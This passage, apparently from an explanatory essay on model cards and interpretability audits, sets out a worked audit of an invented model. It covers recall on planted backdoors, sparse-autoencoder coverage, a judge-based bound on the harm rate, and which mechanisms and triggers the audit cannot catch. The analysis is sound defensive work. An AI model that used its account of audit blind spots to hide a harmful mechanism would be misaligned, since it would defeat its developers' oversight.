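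The blogger thezvi considers other developers' cards less detailed. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi calls OpenAI's tests of that model thin and doubts that they would have revealed new alignment problems. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi contrasts Anthropic's 150 pages with Google's brief report on Gemini 3 Pro, which often mentions a test without giving its result, but complains that Anthropic also does this in several places. A longer card gives readers more to check, but they can't infer recall from its length.

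### A coverage statement for the invented audit

The auditors of the invented model could state the limits of their audit on one page. Suppose they studied only the middle layer, and the dictionary left 22 per cent of the variance unexplained. They checked 1,000 randomly chosen labels by hand and found 80 wrong, which suggests that about 960,000 of the 12 million labels are wrong. They also planted 14 backdoors in copies of the model, each firing on about one token in a million, and found 13 of them. When they applied the same procedure to ten clean copies, they wrongly flagged one.

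Suppose also that a judging model read the output for every document in the audit sample and recognised no harm. In a separate test it recognised 59 of 59 planted harmful responses, so its recall for responses of that kind is at least 0.95. The sample consists of a million documents of 1,000 tokens each, which gives an upper bound of

3 / (0.95 × 1,000,000) ≈ 3.2 harmful documents in a million

The bound on the judge's recall and the bound on the rate of recognised harm each hold with 95 per cent confidence, so the combined figure holds with at least 90 per cent confidence.

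The auditors would write this statement in the nine audits out of ten that miss the harmful mechanism. After release, the mechanism would fire about 100 times a day. Even if each firing fell in a different document, it would fire in only one document in ten million, about 30 times below the bound. Every line of the statement would be correct, but the developer would still need safeguards, such as run-time detection, for whatever the audit missed.

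| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model | The auditors examined the final weights that the developer plans to release. |
| Unit | The list contains 12 million live latents from one sparse autoencoder. Some may split or combine the model's own features. |
| Layers | The auditors inspected the residual stream at the middle layer. They did not inspect other layers or decompose the weights. |
| Sample | The audit sample is one million documents of 1,000 tokens each, which the auditors chose to resemble expected use. |
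| Labels | A language model wrote most of the labels. In a random check of 1,000, the auditors judged 8 per cent to be wrong. |
| Error | The dictionary leaves 22 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. |
| Recall | The auditors found 13 of 14 planted backdoors that each fire on about one token in a million. With 95 per cent confidence, the procedure finds at least 70 per cent of backdoors of this kind. It wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. |
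| Rate bound | With at least 90 per cent confidence, at most 3.2 in a million documents like those in the sample lead to harm of the kinds on which the auditors tested the judge. At a billion documents a day, this allows up to about 3,200 a day. |
| Not claimed | The auditors do not claim that the list is complete or that the model has no harmful mechanism. The recall figure does not apply to mechanisms that never fire in the sample. The rate bound does not cover triggers that somebody has chosen, text unlike the sample, or harm that the judge cannot recognise. |
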